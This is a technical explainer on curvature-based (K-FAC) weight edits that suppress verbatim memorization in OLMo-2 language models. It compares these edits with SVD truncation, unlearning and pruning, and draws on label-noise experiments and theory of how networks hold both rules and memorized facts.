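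E[(uᵀg)²(vᵀa)²] ≈ E[(uᵀg)²] × E[(vᵀa)²]

For the matrix as a whole, this becomes

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A and G each have perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of A are input directions vⱼ, and the eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared strength of the inputs along vⱼ. The eigenvectors of G are output directions uᵢ, and the eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the loss depends on the output along uᵢ. The estimated curvature of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ is the product λᵢμⱼ, which is low if inputs seldom point along vⱼ or if the loss seldom depends on the output along uᵢ.

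Merullo and colleagues computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text, split into 512-token sequences. They calculated the loss against tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher information requires, so they needed no labels or list of memorized passages.

K-FAC assumes that inputs and gradients are independent, an assumption that is likely to fail for memorized content. Suppose that only one token in 10,000 uses input direction v, that output direction u matters only for that token, and that both squared terms equal 10 on it. The true average of their product is 100/10,000 = 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages, 0.001 each, and gets 0.000001. It therefore makes the narrowest components look even flatter than they are, which helps the method find them but overstates how cleanly curvature separates them.

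A model's confidence also lowers the curvature estimate. A model that is almost certain of the next token will nearly always draw that token from its own predictions, and the gradient will then be close to zero. In a choice between two tokens, the average squared gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely one. This is 0.24 when p is 60% and 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Models are unusually sure of memorized text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) compared the scores of the two most likely next tokens in the language model Pythia-2.8B. The average gap was 8.79 on memorized passages and 2.01 on others, which correspond to odds of about 6,600 to 1 and 7 to 1. So a component can have low curvature either because the text that uses it is rare or because that text is easy for the model to predict.

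### Choosing which components to keep

The next step rewrites the weight matrix W in terms of these directions:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The columns of U_G and U_A are the output and input directions. Each entry cᵢⱼ of C is the strength of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ in the original matrix. Merullo and colleagues call λᵢμⱼ the curvature mass of a component. They keep the highest-mass components first, until the combined mass reaches a fraction ρ of the total. They set the remaining entries of C to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix, with no further training.

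For a two-by-two matrix, let the λ values be 4 and 1, the μ values be 3 and 1, and the coefficients be 2, 5, 1 and 6.

| Component | Curvature mass | Coefficient | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 | keep | keep |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 | delete | keep |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | delete | delete |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 | delete | delete |

The total mass is 20. At ρ = 0.6, the kept components must add up to at least 12. The first is enough by itself, so keeping 60% of the mass means keeping only a quarter of the components. At ρ = 0.75, they must add up to at least 15, so the second is kept too, for a total of 16. The component with the largest coefficient, 6, is removed at both settings because the ranking ignores coefficients.

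### Which directions memorized text uses

Before deleting anything, Merullo and colleagues tested whether memorized passages rely on the flat end of the ranking. They ran memorized and ordinary passages through OLMo-2 7B and measured how strongly each group of directions responded. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the bottom 50% of directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. The response to ordinary text relative to memorized text fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

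They repeated the measurement with singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data because it splits a matrix into components by how much each contributes to the matrix itself. These components also separated the two kinds of text in a few places, but without the steady ordering. In the last layer, the strongest 10% of components responded 26% more to memorized text, so deleting the weak ones there would have kept the components that respond more to it.

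This is evidence that memorized content can be located, but only approximately. Memorized passages tend to enter the layer along less common directions, though with a difference of about a quarter, every group of directions responds to both kinds of text. The test also used only the input directions from A, with the gradients helping to sort them into groups, so it doesn't show how much the gradient half of K-FAC adds.

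### What the edit does to recitation

Each MLP in OLMo-2 has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices read the incoming vector, and the layer multiplies their outputs together. The down matrix writes the result back. The edit changes the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers and keeps 60% of the curvature mass in each matrix.

Merullo and colleagues compared the curvature-based method with two alternatives. Balanced Subnet is an unlearning method that trains on a list of passages to suppress. SVD truncation deletes the weakest components in the singular value decomposition. The table gives the percentage of passages that each version of the model reproduces exactly.

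| Model | Version | Training passages | Unseen quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| | SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | Balanced Subnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| | Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
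| | SVD truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The quotations are the stronger test because none of the methods had used them for training or tuning. Balanced Subnet did well on text similar to its training passages but left 60% of the quotations intact, while the curvature edit left 16.1%. This is good evidence that the curvature edit acts on something memorized passages have in common.

The quotations still survived more often than the training passages did. One reason may be that the model has to supply only eight tokens of a quotation but 48 of a training passage. Another may be that a famous line appears in many documents, so the directions that carry it should be less flat. A few of the published samples fit this second explanation. The edited 7B model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly and finished a verse from the Gospel of Matthew, but it misquoted the opening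 of the first Harry Potter novel, placing Privet Drive in London.

Exact matching can overstate the effect of the edit. When the edited 7B model continued the list of numbers that increase by ten, it wrote 019, 029 and 039 instead of 018, 028 and 038. The test counts that passage as forgotten, although the model evidently kept the pattern and each number was off by only one.

The curvature edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, so the edited model predicts ordinary text about as well as the unedited 1B model, whose perplexity is 23.19. Merullo and colleagues also measured how well each edit preserved the order of the model's ten most likely next tokens, on a scale where 1 means no change. Balanced Subnet scored 0.97 and the curvature edit 0.91, so the curvature edit changed the rankings more, even though it left the model with lower perplexity than Balanced Subnet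 did.

Merullo and colleagues also ran a stress test that shifts the position of the prompt. The average stretch of exactly matching text grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3 after the curvature edit, from 4.6 to 9.8 after Balanced Subnet, and from 6.3 to 12.8 after SVD truncation. They note that older unlearning methods did worse, with one going from 19 tokens to 35. That is right in absolute terms, but the average stretch roughly doubled for all of these methods. Some of what the edit suppresses is therefore still in the weights and can be recovered with a different prompt.

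### How much depends on curvature

On the 7B model, SVD truncation does about as well as the curvature edit without measuring curvature. The curvature edit left about 82 of the 512 quotations intact and SVD truncation left about 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SVD truncation did slightly better on the training passages. The best version of SVD truncation changed only layer 21, mainly the gate matrix.

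Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may delete much the same content. Training may have made each matrix respond most strongly to the directions its inputs use most, which would align the strongest singular components with the high-curvature ones. They did not test this directly. The difference is clearer in the 1B model, where SVD truncation left 39.6% of the quotations, while the curvature edit left 27.7% and had slightly lower perplexity. They also warn that truncation can make text ungrammatical, although they saw only two examples. Overall, curvature seems to be the better guide, but its advantage is clear in only one of the two models.

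Removing attention heads, an entirely different method, also reduces memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested this on three models of 1.5 to 6.9 billion parameters. They attached an on-off switch to each head and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the model's error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of passages the model recited from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, and perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, recited passages fell from 20,000 to 3,500.

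As a control, which the OLMo-2 comparison lacks, they also removed the same number of heads, 729, from GPT-2-XL at random. This suppressed recitation even more, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Almost any large disturbance will evidently stop most recitation, so a method should be judged by what it leaves working. By that standard, the evidence for head removal is still weak. It covers only language modeling, and most of it comes from the benchmark used to choose the heads. The lower perplexity may also partly reflect the switches adapting the model to Wikipedia's style.

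Choosing heads with a different benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, gave a different set. Removing those heads also suppressed recitation, though less strongly. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention layers. Edits to the MLPs have also succeeded, and together these results suggest that reciting a passage requires many parts of a model to work together. If so, stopping recitation by removing one part does not show that the memory was stored there.

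### Tuning and pruning

Computing curvature requires no labels, but the curvature edit also relies on some known memorized text to choose which layers to edit and how aggressively. Merullo and colleagues tried editing layers singly and in groups of up to three, retaining between 60% and 90% of the mass, and judged the results on about 500 passages they knew the model had memorized. They chose to retain 60%, the most aggressive setting in that range. Goodfire acknowledges the reliance on memorized passages in a footnote and hopes that dataset statistics alone will eventually be enough.

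The need for labels is a small practical burden, since 500 passages are easy to find for a model with public training data, but it matters more for the theory. If flatness alone marked memorized content, the edit should work in any layer that holds such content. The search picks three layers out of 32, which shows that curvature separates memorization well in some layers but does not show how well it does so in the others. The search did not use the quotations, however, so it cannot explain the result on them.

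Deleting flat directions is also an old idea. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1989, removes the weights whose loss should hurt a network least. Near a minimum of the error, setting a weight to zero raises the error by approximately

½ × curvature × (weight)²

*EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) applied this formula to the same K-FAC directions six years before the curvature edit. The method rewrites each layer in those directions, removes the rows and columns whose removal is predicted to do the least damage, and retrains the network. Removing 78% of the weights in VGG19, an image classifier, this way lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.17% to 93.98%. A skeptic could say that the curvature edit is ordinary pruning, and that recitation disappears because pruning removes whatever a network uses least.

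The two scores differ because pruning includes the squared coefficient and curvature mass leaves it out. In the two-by-two example, the predicted damage from deleting each component, in the order of the table, is 24, 50, 1.5 and 18. A pruner would delete the third component first, since its coefficient is only 1. The curvature edit deletes the fourth first, although its coefficient of 6 makes its predicted damage twelve times that of the third. One might expect a stored exception to have a large coefficient in a flat direction, because it matters a great deal to very few inputs. Leaving out the coefficient may therefore make the edit better at finding memorized content but worse at protecting the rest of the model. The 20% rise in perplexity fits this, because a good pruning method would be designed to avoid such a rise.

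Comparing the two scores on the same model would settle how much the difference matters. omrifahn set out to do this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the project's instructions, the original paper does not say which layers were edited at that size, so the project uses layers 11 to 13 of 16, at about the same relative depth as in the 7B model. The project provides code for both scores but lists only the results expected from the original paper.

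### An independent test in small networks

Bernstein and colleagues ran the closest independent test. They used networks small enough to compute each layer's exact Fisher information, so K-FAC's independence assumption could not have produced the separation by itself. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels, which the network could fit only by memorizing them. Then they projected the weights of one layer at a time onto that layer's sharpest directions and discarded the rest.

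In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on ordinary images, while the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as directions were restored, and no setting separated them. The separation exists without K-FAC, but only in some layers, so the method seems to require a search over layers. In small transformers that Bernstein and colleagues trained on artificial regression problems, the projection separated memorized problems from new ones in an MLP layer but only did harm in the attention layer of the same block.

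They also tested the averaging argument more directly, by measuring which images contribute to each direction in the first layer. As the theory predicted, ordinary images dominated the sharpest directions and noise images were concentrated in the flattest. In a second network, trained with 10% of its labels wrong, mislabeled and correctly labeled images instead contributed in a constant ratio from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Mislabeled images still look like ordinary photographs, so they probably use many of the same directions as correctly labeled ones. Memorized sentences in a language model may be more like mislabeled photographs than pure noise, since they consist of ordinary words and grammar.

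The data used for the estimate also mattered. In one of the later layers of the mislabeled network, the sharp directions favored correct labels clearly when Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher information from correctly labeled images only, but much less clearly when they included the mislabeled ones. This implies that the text sample used to compute A and G could affect the outcome for language models. A sample full of memorized passages would make the directions those passages use look sharper, so the edit would be more likely to keep those directions.

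Neither group has tested the idea on a large model. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change qualitatively with model size, and the largest model that Merullo and colleagues edited has 7 billion parameters. The gap between the curvature edit and SVD truncation narrowed sharply between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so results from small models are a poor guide to which method would work better in a large one.

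## When removing memorized noise improves a network

The curvature edit made OLMo-2 7B worse at predicting ordinary text, but similar edits have sometimes made networks more accurate when researchers had trained them on deliberately corrupted data. Because the researchers added the noise themselves, they can usually check whether an edit restores the right answers.

### Wrong labels in a vision transformer

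Merullo and colleagues trained their vision transformer for 300 passes through the ImageNet photographs, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They estimated curvature with K-FAC, as they did for OLMo-2, using 10,000 of the training images. They then edited the MLPs in the first and last of the network's 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. For comparison, they truncated the same layers with SVD, keeping 5% of the components.

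The table shows how often each version of the network gives the mislabeled training images their planted label or their true one, and its accuracy on validation images, which were not used in training.

| Version | Planted label | True label | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

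The curvature edit removed nearly all of the planted labels, and in two cases out of three the network predicted the true label instead. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. The network had never been trained on the true labels of these images, so it must have worked them out from what it had learned about other images. The edited network treated the mislabeled images almost as if they were new, with accuracy only about five points below its accuracy on the validation images.

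A network trained without any wrong labels reached 77.2% on the validation images. The planted labels had therefore lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, and the edit recovered 4.7 of them, a little under half. Elsewhere in the paper, Merullo and colleagues give the noisy network's accuracy as 68.7%, which would mean the edit recovered only about a third of the loss.

SVD truncation suppressed the planted labels equally well but raised validation accuracy by only 0.8 points. So forgetting wrong labels is not enough to make a network much better. The removal also has to preserve what the network uses for everything else. The curvature method clearly did this better here, although the two methods had performed about equally on OLMo-2 7B.

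It is less clear how much of the 4.7-point gain came from removing the wrong labels. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the edit acts as regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization can also help a network whose labels are all correct. The same edit to the network trained without noise would show how much of the gain is unrelated to wrong labels, but they do not report that test.

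The separation also depends on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights toward zero, so that only weights the data keep reinforcing stay large. Merullo and colleagues trained versions of the network with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6. With more weight decay, the sharp and flat directions usually differed more in how they responded to mislabeled images. The difference jumped at around 0.3, the standard setting for this kind of network and the one they used for their main results. A network trained with little weight decay might benefit less from the edit.

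### How memorized noise affects new inputs

Storing a wrong label for one photograph can make a network worse at classifying others, whereas a wrong number in a phone book doesn't affect the other entries. Bernstein and colleagues explain this effect with a linear model that is simple enough to solve exactly.

Each example in their model has r informative features, which determine the correct outputs, and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers unrelated to the outputs. The barcode features differ from one example to the next, so they can identify an example. Some of the training outputs have the wrong sign.

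Each informative feature is either +μ or −μ, and the matching output is +a or −a, with the same sign. The sign of the training output flips with probability ρ. On average, the training output is (1 − 2ρ) times the correct output, and a linear model can fit this average with a smaller weight. The rest is noise with variance 4a²ρ(1 − ρ) per output.

Nothing in the inputs truly predicts this noise, but in a limited training set some barcode features will happen to correlate with it, and least-squares fitting uses every such correlation. If three examples with flipped signs all have large values of the 17th barcode feature, the model can fit them better by giving that feature some weight, which is how this model memorizes. On a new example, the 17th feature has a new random value, so the same weight adds a random error to the output.

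Deleting the barcode weights after fitting removes these errors. It lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

ΔR = Tr(Σ_ξ) · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of training examples and Tr(Σ_ξ) is the variance of the noise added up over all the outputs. To see where the fraction comes from, note that fitting the informative features uses up r of the n examples, in the sense that n − r independent pieces of information remain for fitting the barcodes. A standard result for regression on random features then gives each barcode weight an expected squared size of the noise variance divided by n − r − d − 1. Since a barcode feature's average square is 1, each weight adds exactly that much to the squared error on a new example, and there are d of them. The formula holds as long as n − r is greater than d + 1.

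With d = 50, n = 200 and r = 9, the fraction is 50/140, or about 0.36. If each correct output is +1 or −1 and 20% of the signs are flipped, the noise variance is 0.64 per output and 5.76 for all nine. Deleting the barcode weights then lowers the squared error by about 2.1, compared with a squared error of 9 for a model that always answers zero. The fraction falls to 0.05 with 1,000 training examples and rises to 5 with 70. Memorized noise is therefore most harmful when a model has barely enough data for the number of features it uses.

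Deleting the barcode weights does not repair all the damage, because the flipped signs also made the weights on the informative features too small. With 20% of signs flipped, those weights produce answers that are on average only 60% as large as they should be. Something similar may help explain why the vision transformer recovered less than half of its lost accuracy. The network trained without noise also had the advantage of learning from the correct labels of the other 10% of images, which deleting weights cannot provide.

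### When useful features are lost with the noise

The formula requires knowing which features are the barcodes. Nobody knows this in a real network, so the edit has to rank directions by curvature and delete the flattest. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a direction is proportional to the average square of the inputs along it, so the edit is ranking directions by how much the inputs vary. A useful feature that varies only a little can then look just like a barcode.

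How much variation is enough depends on the amount of data. The barcode features all have a true variance of 1, but in a limited sample some combinations of them appear to vary more than others. According to Bernstein and colleagues, an informative feature stands out from them only if

μ² > 1 + √(d/(n − r))

where μ² is the feature's variance. In the example with 50 barcode features and 200 training examples, the threshold is 1.51. A feature with a variance of 2 gets a direction mostly to itself and survives the cut. One with a variance of 1.3 blends into the barcode directions, so any cut that removes the noise also removes part of the feature. With 1,000 examples the threshold falls to 1.22, and the second feature would survive as well.

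The threshold does not depend on how well a feature predicts the output, so a faint but perfectly reliable feature could still be lost. The curvature edit puts rarely used techniques in a language model at similar risk.

Whether to cut at all therefore depends on how much noise there is. When few signs are flipped, the model's error keeps falling as more directions are kept, so it is best to keep them all. When many are flipped, keeping only some of the directions gives the lowest error, because deleting more would lose too much of the useful features and deleting fewer would leave too much noise. So the same cut could improve a network trained on many wrong labels and harm one trained on few.

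### Mislabeled photographs

Mislabeled photographs have true labels that a network can recover, unlike the images of pure noise that Bernstein and colleagues suppressed with a first-layer cut in their ResNet-20. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, keeping only the first layer's sharpest directions left some of the planted labels in place, but the network gave many of the mislabeled images their true labels, at a rate well above chance. The cut also recovered true labels in the third-to-last layer, provided that the Fisher information was computed only from correctly labeled images.

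The choice of images mattered even more when they cut the whole network at once, combining the measurements from all the layers and ignoring any interactions between them. With correctly labeled images, the sharpest directions mainly carried the true task. With a sample of all the training images, this separation broke down across the whole network, although individual layers still showed some. That makes it harder to repair a network, because picking out the correctly labeled images requires already knowing which labels are wrong. The vision transformer result is more encouraging, because the edit worked with 10,000 images that Merullo and colleagues took from the training set. About one in ten of those images would have had a planted label, unless they filtered those out.

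A cut can recover true labels even though mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed to the first layer's sharp and flat directions in a constant ratio. An image's contribution measures how sensitive the network's output is to a direction, not which label the direction favors. The output for a photograph of a dog labeled "truck" probably depends both on directions that help recognize dogs and on others that override them for this one image. If a cut removes mainly the second kind, the network will classify the photograph as a dog again.

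Bernstein and colleagues also tried to remove the memory of one image at a time. Memories look flat only in an average over many images, so they computed the Fisher information for that image alone and deleted its sharpest directions. The network then gave mislabeled images their true label more often than the planted one. Other memories were almost unaffected. After nine directions were deleted for one mislabeled image, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabeled images their planted labels. This supports the assumption that each wrong label is stored in largely separate directions.

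Images of pure noise were less independent of each other. Deleting nine directions for one of them made the network misclassify about a quarter of the whole set, perhaps because such images resemble each other. Even for a mislabeled photograph, deleting nine directions lowered test accuracy from 73.4% to 72.4%. If these losses add up, removing a few dozen wrong labels this way would reduce accuracy more than the labels did.

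### Neurons that store only noise

The vision transformer and ResNet-20 learned to recognize photographs, a task whose rule nobody can write down. For modular addition, researchers know both the rule and what a network that has learned it looks like inside. Modular addition is ordinary addition, except that the count starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97.

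Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a two-layer network with 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 possible sums. They replaced the answers to 35% of the training sums (about 1,650) with random numbers. Without regularization, the network memorized nearly all the wrong answers and also got nearly all the unseen sums right.

A network can solve modular addition with waves. The weights of each neuron rise and fall regularly over the numbers from 0 to 96, each at some frequency k. Together, the neurons give a candidate answer q for the sum m + n a score proportional to

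Σ cos(2πk(m + n − q)/97)

where the sum runs over the frequencies. At the correct answer, every wave is at its peak and the score is high. At any other answer, some waves are up and others are down, so they largely cancel. A neuron with regular, wave-like weights is therefore likely to be helping with the rule.

Doshi and colleagues measured this regularity with the inverse participation ratio. If f is the strength of each frequency in a neuron's weights, the ratio is

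IPR = Σ|f|⁴ / (Σ|f|²)²

The ratio equals 1 when the weights contain a single frequency and 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong. The trained network had two distinct groups of neurons, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

They then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the least regular neurons first gradually erased the wrong answers but left the network able to solve unseen sums, whereas after removing the most regular first, the network lost that ability but still gave the wrong answers. This double dissociation is a much clearer result than the small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the pruning could hardly improve the network, which was already close to perfect on unseen sums despite having memorized 1,650 wrong answers.

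Regularization during training can make pruning unnecessary. With enough weight decay, the network learned both the rule and the wrong answers, then forgot the wrong answers. Its accuracy on the training labels dropped from 100% to about 65% because it solved the corrupted sums correctly. Weight decay did this by turning the irregular neurons into regular ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had the same effect on them. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the irregular neurons in place but reduced their effect. With very high weight decay, however, the network learned the rule and then forgot that too.

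Neurons do not always have such distinct roles. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 113, with wrong answers for up to 80% of the training sums. They mostly used the more common ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, whereas Doshi and colleagues' main network squares each neuron's input, which simplifies the mathematics.

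Removing the least regular neurons from these networks helped when few training answers were wrong, but much less when many were. Liu and Lu got far better results by keeping every neuron and reducing its weights to their strongest frequency. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, this raised accuracy on unseen sums from a low level to nearly 100%. The network had already learned the rule, but the memorized answers had masked it. The frequencies they filtered out could still reproduce most of the wrong answers by themselves, but were of little use on unseen sums.

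In these networks, the rule and the noise shared neurons but used different patterns of weights within them. An editing method can therefore separate them only if it works on components that do not mix the two. Curvature directions can combine weights from several neurons, so removing them might work where pruning whole neurons fails, but Liu and Lu did not test this. Their filter works only because they knew in advance that the rule consists of waves. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model reasons in English, and Liu and Lu expect that fully separating reasoning from memorization in practice will take new training methods or architectures.

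In the same experiments, the filter also improved networks trained only on correct answers, so a rise in accuracy after a cut is weak evidence that memorized noise was the problem. This makes the missing control in the vision transformer experiment more important. A common alternative to cutting is to stop training before the network memorizes the wrong labels. That would not have been a simple remedy here, because early in training these networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. Once a network was large enough to memorize every wrong answer, increasing its size further usually improved its accuracy on unseen sums, or at least did not lower it.

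### One network that holds both

Memorized noise did almost no harm in one arithmetic network but hid the rule in others. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives an exact account of when a learner can hold both a rule and arbitrary facts.

In their model, each input is a long list of random numbers. A hidden rule divides the input space with a flat boundary and labels inputs on one side +1 and those on the other −1. A fraction ε of the training examples are "facts", labeled by coin flip instead. The learner is not told which examples are facts. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the label of every fact.

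A linear classifier cannot do both well, because it has only one boundary. If that boundary matches the rule, it gets half of the coin flips wrong, and if it bends toward the facts, it gets more of the new inputs wrong. Kernel methods have more freedom. They keep the training examples and classify an input by a weighted vote, in which an example counts for more if it is similar to the input. Let K(ρ) be the similarity the method assigns to two inputs with correlation ρ. When the inputs are long enough, only two properties of K affect the result:

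μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first is how quickly similarity increases between inputs that are almost unrelated. The learner learns the rule through this part, because it gives every example a small influence on how every input is classified. The second is the extra similarity between an input and an exact copy of itself, which lets the learner store each training example separately. A new input is almost unrelated to all of the stored examples, so this storage doesn't affect how the learner classifies it.

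For learners that minimize squared error, the best balance between the two is

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This comes to 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts, 1.45 when 20% are and 5.28 when half are, so a learner with more facts to store needs more private space. With this balance, the learner recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any kernel method of this type can. For example, with 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples for every number in an input, it misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs. The best possible method, even one that ignores the facts, would misclassify 20.1%.

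With less private space than this, the learner does best on new inputs when a penalty keeps its weights small. The penalty makes it forget some of the facts, and this forgetting improves its use of the rule. With the ideal balance, forgetting does not help. With too much private space, the learner remembers all the facts but learns the rule less well, and a penalty makes it learn the rule even worse. Two learners that store the same facts can therefore differ in whether forgetting them would help.

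Farné and colleagues also ran a version of this test on real photographs. They trained networks to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and added 1,228 automobiles with random labels to make a training set of 6,144 images. They then froze every layer except the last, which they refitted with penalties of different strengths. When the frozen layers had random weights, the network with the best penalty for telling cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the automobile labels. In a trained four-layer network, the best penalty for cats and dogs still let the network reproduce every automobile label. Training had evidently changed how the frozen layers represented the images, so that memorizing the automobile labels did not interfere with telling cats from dogs. Farné and colleagues do not explain how training did this, and they warn that the number of layers may not be the cause.

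The theory is incomplete for large datasets. With squared error, quadrupling the number of examples eventually only halves a kernel method's error, while the best possible method would cut its error to a quarter. When the theory was published, it was an open question whether any network could match the faster rate and still remember the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* studies this question in a simplified transformer and proves that the added error from memorizing the facts equals a measure of how well the network can localize them. In this transformer, one part of the internal representation carries the rule, and a separate random part is independent of it.

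### Noise that contradicts the rule

During training, a fact in the rules-and-facts model is identical to a wrong label, and the two differ only in how the learner is scored. The random labels are errors the learner should ignore if the test covers only the rule, but they are knowledge if it also covers recall. If the vision transformer were also scored on recall, the edit to it would count as a severe failure.

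Planted labels are also unlike most of what a language model memorizes, because they contradict the rule the network is being trained to learn. Once the memorized label "truck" is removed for a certain dog, the network can use the general features of dogs to give a better answer. No such general knowledge can replace a minor poet's birthplace, so a language model that loses it can only guess a plausible town. Since the birthplace did not conflict with grammar or logic, there is no reason to expect its removal to improve either. The test with cats, dogs and automobiles is closer to this case because the random labels applied to different objects from the rule, and forgetting them did not improve the trained four-layer network.

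Some true content contradicts a rule. Farné and colleagues give the example of English verbs, where "jump" becomes "jumped" but "go" becomes "went". A model that lost its memory of "went" might apply the general rule more consistently and write "goed". *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyzes a related problem. A learner has to infer an order from comparisons (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C) but also remember an exception. In both cases, removing the exception makes the model's answers more regular but less accurate.

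Memorized content can do harm even when it is correct. Bernstein and colleagues found this in a small transformer that learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained up to 20 pairs of an input x, a list of five numbers, and an output y = w·x. The hidden list of weights w was different for each task, and the model had to infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the last output. The training answers were all correct, but they came from a limited set of tasks. The model first became good at new tasks. With further training, it memorized the training tasks and got worse at new ones.

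Keeping only the sharpest directions in the MLP in the second of the model's three blocks partly reversed this. The model did worse on the memorized tasks but better on new ones, closing about half of the gap to its best performance earlier in training. The same cut in any other part of the model made it worse at both. The gain probably came because a model that has memorized a set of tasks tends to treat a new task as one of them, even when the examples in the prompt indicate a different task. Karpathy suspects that language models have this kind of interference.

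The result shows that such interference can happen and that a cut can relieve it without retraining, but not that this interference occurs in large language models. This model represented each token with only 32 numbers and was trained on a single type of problem. It overfitted because it had few training tasks, whereas a language model's training text contains an enormous variety of them. Stopping the training at the right moment would also have worked better than the cut, which recovered only half of what the extra training had lost.

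## Which abilities survive the curvature edit, and why arithmetic suffers

Unlike the labels planted in the vision transformer, most of what a language model stores is correct, so the main question is how much damage the curvature edit does. Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B on standard benchmarks before and after editing three of its MLP layers. The edited model could still handle most logic puzzles and answer questions about a text in its prompt, but it lost a fair number of facts and became much worse at arithmetic.

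### Scores before and after

The table gives the share of its original score that the model kept in each group of tasks, with one example task per group.

| Kind of task | Share of score kept | Example | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Fact recall | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page | 78.0% | 64.8% |
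| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |

The two versions of TriviaQA are the most useful comparison because they use the same kind of question. After the edit, the model's score fell 13.2 points without the Wikipedia page and 4.0 points with it. Most of the loss therefore came from missing facts, not from a failure to understand the question or phrase an answer. The page had not helped the unedited model, but the edited model scored 7.2 points higher with it than without it, so it could evidently look up some of what it had lost.

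The ranges in the table leave out some of the worst results. The model's average over the 27 BigBench-Hard tasks fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%, but its score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original and far below the table's range for mathematics. Its score on counting objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. These two tasks account for about 60% of the total loss, and the other 25 lost an average of one point.

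The pattern is similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of school and university exam questions with up to ten options each. Accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics, from 26.1% to 20.4% in business, and from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry, which is barely better than guessing. It fell by less than two points each in law, history and philosophy, and did not fall in psychology or computer science. The subjects with the largest drops tend to involve calculation, though accuracy also fell by 4.4 points in health, which involves little.

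The arithmetic losses don't seem to come only from general damage to the model, though such damage could hurt arithmetic first because one wrong digit spoils an answer. The unlearning method Balanced Subnet provides a partial check. It raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but left GSM8K at 61.0%, TriviaQA at 76.6% and multistep arithmetic at 27.2%, all well above the scores after the curvature edit. On a task about the natural order of adjectives, however, Balanced Subnet cut the score from 77.2% to 58.8%, while the curvature edit cut it only to 72.8%. If the edits differed only in how much general damage they did, the same edit would have done worse on every task.

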